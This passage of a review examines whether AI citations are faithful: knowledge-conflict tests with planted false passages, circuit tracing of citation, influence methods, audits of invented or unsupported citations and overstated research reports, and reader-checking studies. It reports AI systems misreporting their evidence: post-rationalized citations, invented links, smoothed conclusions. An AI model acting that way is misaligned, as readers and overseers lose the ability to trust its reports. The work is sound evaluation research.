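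Each system worked under two instructions. The strict one told it to treat the documents as the main source of truth, "even if the documents appear mistaken". The soft one allowed it to use the documents but told it to prefer its own knowledge when they conflicted with well-known facts. These are the percentages of correct answers that systems replaced with the planted false one, averaged over the systems in each group:

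| Systems | TriviaQA, strict | TriviaQA, soft | HotpotQA, strict | HotpotQA, soft | Medical exam, strict | Medical exam, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven large models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 10 | 26 | 12 | 24 | 11 |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37 | 25 | 43 | 25 | 40 | 23 |
| Four search agents | 48 | 38 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-5.6 adopted the false answer for 20% of the questions under the strict instruction and 8% under the soft one. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 16% and 6%. The higher rates under the strict instruction are expected, since it calls for deference, but even then both models usually didn't adopt the false answer.

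The search agents followed false passages most often, and the soft instruction made the smallest difference to them. Their training on retrieved text might explain this, but they differ from the other systems in other ways too. Each system was tested on its own set of questions, those it could answer closed-book, so small differences between systems mean little.

Annotators checked 1,000 edited passages and found that 88% met all the criteria, which included supporting the false answer and not revealing the true one. Excluding the faulty edits slightly widened the gap between the instructions.

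The false answer also replaced the right one more often when it appeared at the end of the passage (37% of the time) than in the middle or at the beginning (30–31%), averaged over all 15 systems on TriviaQA under the strict instruction. In the planting test, Khan and Bhuyan always added their four words at the end, which they list as a possible bias.

Deferring to the documents would be reasonable if it also corrected more mistakes. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it does in a separate experiment, which gave two small models 500 questions with both true and false passages.

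| | Llama-3-8B, soft | Llama-3-8B, strict | Qwen3-8B, soft | Qwen3-8B, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers replaced after a false passage | 50.5% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 63.8% |
| Wrong answers corrected after a true passage | 72.4% | 70.4% | 72.9% | 73.0% |

The strict instruction made false passages more damaging and had no clear effect on how often true ones helped. True passages corrected most of the closed-book mistakes under either instruction, so both models could already use them well without being told to trust them. Whether this also holds for larger models is unknown.

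These results show that faithfulness and accuracy can conflict. In one case, Llama-3-8B correctly answered "Tomb Raider" without documents. When given a passage in which the answer had been changed to "Uncharted", it kept "Tomb Raider" under the soft instruction but switched to "Uncharted" under the strict one. Citing the edited passage would have been faithful for the false answer, "Uncharted", but unfaithful for the correct answer, "Tomb Raider".

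A developer who rewarded only faithful citations could therefore produce a model that repeats its sources' errors. A model could avoid the dilemma by reporting that the passage conflicts with what it learned in training. Zhou and colleagues asked for a single short answer, so their experiment doesn't show how often models would report such conflicts.

The experiment also cannot show how a model reaches its answer when the passage is true. If the answer changes after an edit, the text can override the model's memory on that question, and if it stays the same, memory is enough to produce it. In ordinary use, the passage and the memory usually agree, so either or both could have produced the answer.

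### Tracing a citation inside the model

One way around this problem is to look at the calculations that lead to a citation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, June 2026) does this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Van Dort and Heuss gave the model simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", each with a one-sentence document. In one run the document contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"), and in the other it was a similar sentence about something else. They told the model to add a citation only if it used the document, so after "Kampala" it had to produce either an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop.

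The researchers used activation patching. They copied the numbers that one part of the network had computed in one run into the same part in the other run, and measured how this changed the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{irrelevant}}{\text{relevant} - \text{irrelevant}}$$

Each term is the model's raw score for the bracket minus its raw score for the full stop. Suppose this difference is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one. If patching one component into the second run raises the difference to −2, the component's score is 2/8, or 0.25, which means it has restored a quarter of the tendency to cite.

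An early layer processed the name "Uganda" in the document in a way that later affected the same name in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but copying the network's internal state at "Uganda" in the question between runs restored or removed the citation. The state seems to record that the document mentions the same country. Components in the middle layers then add more signals, and later layers raise the score of the bracket. Disrupting one middle component removed more than 60% of the citation behavior, but no single component could restore more than a fraction of it.

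If the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there, we would expect its internal state at the answer, "Kampala", to be decisive for the citation. That state wasn't among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites depends largely on matching names, in a process that may run alongside the one that produces the answer.

They could also change the citations while barely affecting the answers. Making the components that favor citing 20% stronger restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on accuracy. Weakening the necessary components removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations but slightly reduced accuracy. This is good evidence that the two processes are at least partly separate. It also shows how a developer could make a model cite more often without making it rely more on its documents.

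The evidence for name matching is less convincing. In these pairs, the document that named the right country also contained the answer, so the model only needed to match the name. A better test would have used a document that named Uganda but didn't contain the answer, such as one about its nightlife. van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say whether "Kampala" came from the document or from the model's memory. They list this as a limitation, along with having studied only one small model. Still, the planting test, which used a different model and method, also suggests that citations depend on surface matches.

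### Estimating influence by removing text

The removal measures that DeYoung and colleagues used for supporting facts also work for whole answers with many retrieved sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed an early method for language models. It removes random sets of sentences from the input and records how probable the original answer remains each time. Then it fits a simple formula to the results:

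$$\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $f(v)$ is the probability of the original answer, $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is still in the input and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is a constant. The weight $w_i$ is the estimated influence of sentence $i$. The left side is the log odds of the answer, which is about 3 for a probability of 95% and about −3 for 5%. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the method pushes small weights to zero and needs few trials. In one example, 32 trials were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

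Removing sentences in combination also helps when evidence is redundant, because DeYoung and colleagues' comprehensiveness score can then be misleadingly low. Suppose two sentences both say that Roosevelt was born in 1882. The middle column gives the log odds of "1882" for a model that doesn't remember the date, and the right column gives them for a model that does.

| Sentences left in the input | Model doesn't remember | Model remembers |
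|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 |
| Only the first | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second | 3 | 3 |
| Neither | −3 | 3 |

Removing either sentence alone changes nothing for either model. With all four combinations, the weight of the first sentence is the average log odds with it minus the average without it. For the model that doesn't remember, that is

$$\frac{3+3}{2} - \frac{3-3}{2} = 3$$

and the second sentence gets the same weight. For the model that remembers, both weights are 0. The method can thus distinguish an answer that depends on redundant evidence from one that needs no evidence.

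Like comprehensiveness, though, it can't show that the second model ignored the sentences. *The Deterministic Horizon* nevertheless counts a citation as valid only if removing the cited text changes the output. By that standard, hardly any model could give a valid citation for Berlin being the capital of Germany, since almost all would give that answer without the source. The standard makes more sense for facts that a model is unlikely to know.

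Repeating the trials for every answer takes a lot of computation. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) reduced it by using the attention weights that a model already computes when it writes an answer. Averaged attention had been an unreliable guide to influence, partly because a model has many attention heads, separate components that focus on different parts of the text. For a question about a football kicker's shortest field goal, one head focused on the three distances in the text, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while others focused on unrelated words.

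Their method, AT2, learns a weight for each attention head. It removes random parts of the input for a set of training examples and adjusts the weights until the weighted attention predicts the effect of the removals. It can then estimate how much each part of the input influenced a new answer without removing anything. It did about as well as methods that run many removals for every answer, and was several times faster. But it requires access to the model's attention scores, which users of commercial assistants don't normally have.

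### Who needs a faithful citation

A reader who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany can see that the first document says so, and doesn't need to know how the model came up with "Berlin". Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that for someone deciding whether to accept an AI's advice, the faithfulness of an explanation is "largely irrelevant", and that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it helps the person verify the advice. Their main example is a program that reports that a maze is solvable and highlights a path to the exit, which anyone can check in seconds, however the program found it.

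Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion for question answering. They distinguish sources that support an answer from training documents that caused the model to give it. Whether a source supports an answer doesn't depend on which model gave the answer. They list question answering and fact checking among the uses that need only supporting sources, while debugging a model needs both kinds.

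This argument seems right for a claim that the reader can check against a source they trust. Wallat and colleagues reply that in law and medicine the documents can be too complex for a simple check. A patient who can't follow a paper on drug interactions may accept the answer because the paper comes from a good journal. If the model wrote the answer from memory and attached the paper afterwards, the journal's reputation is little help in judging how the model arrived at the answer. Even if the paper influenced the model, the model may have misread it, so such a reader needs assurance both that the paper supports the answer and that the model used it.

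Post-rationalization can also hide disagreement. Suppose a model learned in training that someone runs a company, and its search returns an old article that confirms this and a newer one that names a successor. If the model looks for a passage that fits its answer, it will cite the old article, and a reader who opens only that article will find the claim confirmed. Faithfulness alone doesn't prevent this, since a model could also take the name from the old article and never open the newer one. It would be better to show the reader both articles.

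Faithfulness matters most to people who are responsible for a system's future answers. *The Deterministic Horizon* gives the example of an assistant that cites a paragraph of a document to support a decision about regulatory compliance. If the paragraph caused the decision, later decisions should reflect any changes to it. If the model decided from memory, it may keep applying the old rule while citing the new text.

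Influence scores can also help someone repair a wrong answer. When a model misreads a sentence, a search for supporting text may find nothing, because no passage contains the model's claim. Influence scores can identify the misread sentence, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that they also located text an attacker had planted to control an answer. Deleting or correcting the passage then has a good chance of fixing the problem. If the error came from the model's parameters, changing that passage may make no difference.

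## Audits of deployed systems that cite sources

Researchers outside a company usually can't edit the passages that its product retrieves, but they can open the pages it cites and check whether those pages support the answer. Such an audit measures citation support but can't rule out post-rationalization.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, by Liu, Zhang and Liang, tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in early 2023 with 1,450 queries each. Thirty-four people judged the answers on two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations, and citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision was 74.5%. Uncited statements lowered recall even if they were as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic", since what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

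One answer credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system, but the NASA page it cited reports only that researchers used the telescope to confirm that such a planet exists. A reader who knew little about the telescope would struggle to spot the mistake. Answers that people rated as more fluent and helpful tended to have worse citations. Liu and colleagues suspect that the products with accurate citations often copied closely from the pages they cited, including sentences that didn't fit the question.

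Later audits cover far more citations, because language models do most of the judging.

### Links that lead nowhere

The simplest failure is a link that doesn't open. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses in answers from ten systems. When an address didn't work, they searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, for a saved copy, which would show that the page had once existed. They counted the address as invented if they found none.

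Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search many times and write long reports with citations. The other eight were models with ordinary search.

| System | Addresses | Invented | Dead, but once real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Eight models with search, pooled | 7,839 | 4.8% | 2.0% |

The two agents together invented 10.7% of their addresses, more than twice the rate of the eight other models. This pooled figure is a poor guide to research agents in general because nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses came from the Gemini agent, and OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than the eight models did. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, while other systems may blend patterns from several pages into a plausible new address, but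 they couldn't look inside the products to check.

The rates could be too high, because a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would count as invented. It is therefore doubtful that they are lower bounds, as the paper describes them. The answers came from a benchmark published in 2025, and the systems that wrote them are now old.

Newer systems seem to invent fewer addresses. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted citations from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek into similar categories and found that 1–2% were invented. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 94% of links worked for each of 11 closed models. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks.

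Dead links are also easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether web addresses work, and let them correct their answers before finishing. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify 10–20% of the final addresses, often because a site blocked it. When the researchers tried 600 unclassified addresses in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

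### Pages that don't support the claim

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results, and more than 2 billion people see them. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and got 7,583 Overviews. A language model split these into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the pages that the Overview cited.

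The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with one another on the remaining 1.4%. One Overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another Overview named AXS as a seller of tickets for the Coachella festival, though none of its sources mentioned AXS.

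Nearly one claim in nine was therefore unsupported, but the true share is probably lower. Xu and colleagues didn't fetch pages from YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, so they counted claims that rested on those pages as unsupported. If the missing pages supported every doubtful claim they could have supported, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Weather searches probably inflated the rate too, because the Overviews gave current temperatures and forecasts, and the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers fetched them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, compared with 95% in health.

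Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, used harder questions. They took 11,200 from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people discuss subjects such as programming, law and medicine, and put them to ten models from five companies. This produced 112,000 answers. They tried to fetch every cited address but succeeded with only 58.3%, which left 761,495 citations to judge. A language model compared each cited passage of the answer with its page and gave it a score:

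| Score | Relation between the answer and the page |
|---|---|
| 5 | The page supports every claim |
| 4 | The page supports the claims, but the answer leaves out an important qualification |
| 3 | The answer turns a cautious claim into a certain one, or reverses it |
| 2 | The page has only loosely related evidence |
| 1 | The page supports none of the claims |

The researchers counted scores of 1 and 2 as failures, and 30.6% of the citations failed, most with the lowest score. Answers that reversed their source's meaning scored 3, so the failure rate leaves out some serious errors.

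The rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for GPT-5 mini. Models from the same company usually had similar rates, and Seo and colleagues think the companies' search systems explain much of this. Their method of extracting passages may also have contributed, since they took two sentences around each citation marker for OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity but used the text blocks the companies' software returned for Anthropic and Google. The model itself can matter too. Perplexity's reasoning model gave half as many citations as its standard model, and 18.0% of them failed, compared with 34.1% for the standard model.

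Onweller and colleagues studied long research reports by 14 models. They checked separately whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts. These are the percentages of citations that passed, for six of the models:

| Model | Link works | On topic | Supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
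| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

Someone who clicked a few links and saw relevant pages would think these reports were much better supported than they are. But the test was strict. The researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a page cited for one sentence might have to support several. The sample may also have been small. The study used 130 questions, but the share for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests 30 questions per model.

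Citations got worse as agents searched more. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, for two models and measured how many citations supported the facts:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, but it was nearly three times as large for GPT-5.4 as for Claude. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues suspect that a model with many pages in its input mixes up which fact came from which page. More searching had greatly improved Claude Opus 5's short answers to the hard questions in BrowseComp. The two results are compatible because an agent can find more of the right information and still cite the wrong pages for it.

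### Claims that trace to uncited pages or to no page

A system may have found evidence for a claim even when the citation it gives doesn't support that claim. Amani and colleagues collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of the four chat products, along with records of what the products had searched for and found. They also sent 1,000 prompts directly to the companies' models. They split the answers into claims and looked for support for each claim, first in the citation right after it, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in search results that the answer didn't cite.

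The citation right after a claim supported it in only 30–46% of cases. In answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, uncited search results supported another 14–53% of claims, depending on the product or model. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in any page, cited or uncited.

Readers can't check a claim against a page they never see, even if the claim is right. A claim that no source supports is also more likely to be wrong. On a factuality scale that goes up to 5, ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 when the adjacent citation supported them, 3.33 when only an uncited result did, and 2.84 when nothing did.

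Amani and colleagues suggest that the unsupported claims may come from parametric memory. This is plausible, but matching texts can't establish where a claim came from, since a model may have remembered a fact that also appears in one of its uncited results. Comparisons between the products are also weak, because the researchers used a different judge for each company's answers to avoid sending private conversations to that company's competitors.

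### Conclusions stronger than their evidence

A report can cite a real source for every part of a conclusion and still overstate what the sources show together. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They extracted the main conclusions from research reports by seven systems. For each conclusion, one language model searched all the report's cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched them for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A judge then scored the conclusion for smoothing on a scale from 1 (none) to 5.

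The table gives the results for the largest of the four question sets. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially overstated, and 4 or more means it is severely overstated. DR Tulu and QUEST are open research agents.

| System | Materially overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
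| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Some reports combined findings that nobody had tested together. One concluded that three ways of making a model more efficient would jointly keep it fast at enormous sizes, although the sources had only examined them separately. Other reports extended a result beyond the conditions in which researchers had found it, or made it sound final. One said a method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training on data that differs between institutions, when the sources showed only that the method reduces the problem.

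Whether an overstatement counts as material is partly a matter of opinion. Two people scored the same 73 conclusions and gave identical scores to 58% of them. One of these people gave at least 3 to 62% of the conclusions that the automated judge scored 3 or more. The differences between systems are probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

Agents may overstate their evidence partly because they read so little of it. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, relying on search extracts for the rest. Singha Roy and colleagues had both models write their reports again with the full text of the cited pages, with instructions to match each conclusion to its evidence, or with both. These are the shares of materially overstated conclusions:

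| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full text only | 23% | 51% |
| Full text and instructions | 12% | 25% |

One original report advised against ever permanently freezing a network's old knowledge while it learns new tasks. The version written with the full text and the instructions instead listed freezing as one of several workable methods.

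### Sources that are wrong or unsuitable

A cited page can support an answer and still be unreliable. Xu and colleagues compared the credibility of sites cited in AI Overviews with that of sites in ordinary search results, using scores from 0 to 1 based on ratings of news sites. Sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, while all the results on the first page averaged 0.61. But people are more likely to look at the top results, and the first three averaged 0.75, slightly above the 0.74 for Overviews on the same searches. The credibility of the sources was largely unrelated to whether they supported the claims, so citing more credible sites wouldn't by itself make the claims better supported.

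Seo and colleagues instead scored whether each type of source suited its subject. For example, a forum suits programming but not medicine. By this standard, 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable sources. For GPT-5 the share was only 8.0%, but 42.3% of its citations failed the support test. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 30.1% came from unsuitable sources and 12.3% failed the support test. The standard is crude, since it counts a careful blog post by a doctor as unsuitable for a medical question.

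Still, the type of source can matter a good deal. All ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, so readers could not have told from the conclusion alone that Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs.

In law, a source can be genuine and authoritative but out of date. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal queries to GPT-4 and three research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. In one answer, Lexis+ AI relied on the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*, an abortion case the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer who opened *Casey* would find that standard there and might think the answer was sound.

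Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something. They reported hallucination rates from 17% to 33% for the three tools. A chart reproduced in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and 43% for GPT-4. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately, and the Westlaw tool 42%.

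These rates combine two kinds of error. A summary in infoDOCKET's *AI on Trial* (2024) calls an answer "misgrounded" when it states the law correctly but cites a source that doesn't support it. Such an answer may be harmless until a lawyer puts the citation in a court filing.

The vendors had promoted retrieval as a cure for hallucination, and the study gives good evidence that it wasn't one at the time. The study doesn't show how reliable the tools are now. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the researchers seem to have tested older versions.

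### What opening the link would reveal

The failures in these audits fall into five types, which differ in how easily a reader can detect them.

| Failure | Example | Would opening the link reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| No such page | An address that a research agent invented | Yes, at once, though a deleted page looks the same |
| Page off topic | A link to an article on another subject | Yes, usually at a glance |
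| Page doesn't support the claim | AXS as a seller of Coachella tickets | Yes, but the reader may have to search the whole page |
| Page supports a weaker claim | A method that "fundamentally resolves" a problem it only reduces | Only with close reading, and not if the qualification is in another source |
| Page itself wrong | The overruled standard in *Casey* | No, the reader needs another source or prior knowledge |

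Recent closed models rarely make the first of these errors, and most of their links lead to relevant pages. Their more common failures take longer to detect. A contradiction is often easier to confirm than an omission because one sentence in the source can be enough.

### Why the rates differ

Five models appear in the audits by both Seo and colleagues and Onweller and colleagues. For three of them, the table gives the share of citations that failed the test of support:

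| Model | Answers to Stack Exchange questions | Long research reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 61.1% |

These three models rank in the same order in both audits, but each model's failure rate differs by 16 to 28 percentage points between the two, so an average wouldn't describe either situation.

The failure rate depends heavily on whether researchers count individual claims and citations or whole answers. In the AI Overviews, 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of Overviews contained at least one such claim. Similarly, in the Stack Exchange audit, 13.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations failed, but 62.9% of its answers included a failed citation, because it gave nearly 13 citations per answer.

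The results also depend on the rules for matching claims to pages. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the Overview cited, typically one of eight, while Seo and colleagues required support from the specific page cited for the passage. The first rule is more generous, because many claims in the chat products were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the same answer.

The audit of AI Overviews counted claims as unsupported if they depended on pages the researchers couldn't fetch, which made the Overviews look worse. Seo and colleagues instead left out citations to such pages, and regard their failure rates as lower bounds because forums and blogs blocked access most often. That makes sense for the share of unsuitable sources, but it doesn't follow for citation support, since a forum post can support a claim as well as any other page.

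Automated judges add errors of their own. If $r$ is the true share of unsupported citations, $s$ the share of these that the judge catches, and $t$ the share of supported citations that it correctly passes, then the audit will report

$$r\,s + (1-r)(1-t)$$

A judge that is usually right can still overstate a low failure rate by half. Suppose that 10% of citations are unsupported and the judge is right 93% of the time on both supported and unsupported citations. The reported rate is then 0.10 × 0.93 + 0.90 × 0.07 = 0.156, or about 16%, and four in ten of the citations the judge flags are in fact supported.

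The audits vary widely in how thoroughly they tested their judges. Amani and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people 93% of the time. Seo and colleagues compared theirs with three annotators on 200 citations and found strong agreement. The AI Overviews judge matched people on 98 of 100 verdicts, and both of its mistakes were too generous. But that test had only 20 verdicts of each type, and a judge that is wrong 10% of the time on one type would still get all 20 right about one time in eight. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions but reported no error rate.

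The audits also tested different generations of models. The models in the main comparison of invented addresses date from 2025 or earlier, and Seo and colleagues collected their answers in March and April 2026. Of these audits, only the one on smoothing includes GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. The rise from 74.5% of citations with support in 2023 to 89.0% of claims in the AI Overviews doesn't establish progress, because the two audits used different questions and units, and people judged the citations while a language model judged the claims. Measuring progress would require repeating the same audit on successive models.

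## Studies of whether readers check the evidence

The auditors found unsupported claims by opening the cited pages, and readers could catch many of the same errors that way. Estimates of how often readers open cited pages vary widely, depending on whether researchers ask people about their habits, record their browsing or watch them in an experiment.

### What people report and what their browsers record

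Surveys give the highest figures for how many readers check sources. *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers* (Jarboe, 2026) reports that 50% of daily users of Google's AI Overviews click on the sources, compared with 14% of occasional users. The data come from the research company GWI and seem to be self-reported.

Browsing records give much lower figures. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used records of the pages that 900 consenting US adults visited in March 2025. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary, and they clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of their visits to those pages. The researchers checked only the next page each person opened and the first three sources in each summary, so they must have missed some clicks, but probably not enough to bring the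 figure near 50%.

Both figures could be right. Someone who sees five summaries a day and opens a source for 1% of them does so about once every three weeks, and could truthfully say in a survey that they click on sources. But the number of errors readers catch depends on the share of answers they check, and the browsing records are a better guide to that share.

People in the Pew study also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was a summary (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one). Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found that the difference remained after they adjusted for the length and form of the search and for each person's habits. They add that this kind of data can't establish that the summaries caused the difference.

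In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used a randomized experiment to test whether AI Overviews reduce clicks to outside sites. About 1,000 US users of desktop Chrome installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up, and hardly anyone noticed. When a search triggered an Overview, users made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside sites if it was shown and 0.61 if it was hidden. The share of searches with no outside click was 72% with the Overview and 54% without it.

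Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, reports that links inside the Overviews received only about 7% of the outside clicks. Agarwal and Sen give 8% in a later summary. The higher figure implies about three clicks on cited sources for every 100 Overviews (0.38 × 0.08 = 0.03), which is more than Pew found but still very few.

Chat assistants also lead to few site visits. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. People visited an outside site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. The comparison is rough, because ChatGPT answered many questions without searching, which left no sources to visit. The ChatGPT rate was higher when people were also browsing sites for software developers (13.6%) or academic research (12.9%), perhaps because mistakes matter more to them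 there.

Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking, because people also click on links to buy tickets or watch videos, and many answers aren't worth checking. Still, if people open so few sources for any reason, they can be checking only a small share of answers by reading the cited pages.

### Experiments on trust in citations

Citations may make people trust an answer more even if they never open them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults nine answers that Google's AI search had written, on questions such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. Everyone saw the same text, but a randomly chosen group of 785 also got clickable reference links. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

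The links raised trust by 0.09 points, a small effect. For seven of the questions, Li and Aral also prepared versions in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust in these versions was 0.02 points lower than with valid links, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This doesn't prove that the links misled people, because a broken link doesn't make an answer wrong. The question about government policies to fight inflation is better evidence. Google's answer wrongly included higher government spending and lower taxes, which are measures against deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Participants trusted this answer more with the links than without them.

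Participants with links spent about six seconds longer on each question and made about one extra click for every three questions. The researchers counted clicks anywhere on the page, so they don't know how many people opened a source. Participants got a fixed payment and had little reason to check anything. The experiment took place in March and April 2024, when AI search was new to many participants.

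In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but checking may not have caused this, since people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check.

In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants checked references more often than people did in the browsing records, but still not often. Of the assistants tested, ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking on one. Participants were highly satisfied even with an assistant whose references were less accurate.

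*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports a study in which participants answered questions about a video and could ask an AI assistant for help. When the assistant gave false but plausible answers, up to 51.3% of participants accepted them without checking the video, and accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points. Depending on the condition, only 7.9% to 15.8% asked the assistant and then checked its answers. Participants' confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether or not the assistant gave false answers.

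An honest version of the assistant raised accuracy by up to 35 points, so participants had some reason to rely on it. But they apparently couldn't tell which version they had.

### Judging claims with passages and explanations

People who do look at the evidence can still misjudge it. In an early experiment on how well people use evidence, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*) asked 80 crowd workers to judge whether claims were true or false. Half of the claims were false, and their writers had deliberately made them hard to judge. Each worker judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help.

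Workers judged claims correctly 59% of the time when they saw only the claim. Accuracy rose to 73% with ten retrieved Wikipedia passages and to 74% with a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages. Workers took about 1 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages.

ChatGPT's explanations had the right verdict for 78% of the claims. The table shows the workers' accuracy separately for those claims and for the rest, including for workers who never saw ChatGPT's explanations.

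| What workers saw | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Workers did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help at all. When the explanation was wrong, workers who also saw the passages it cited were right only 43% of the time, which was not significantly better than with the explanation alone. Each condition had only 16 workers, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

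Workers who saw only the explanation usually caught its errors when it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A more capable model would rarely contradict itself so obviously, so its remaining errors may be harder to notice.

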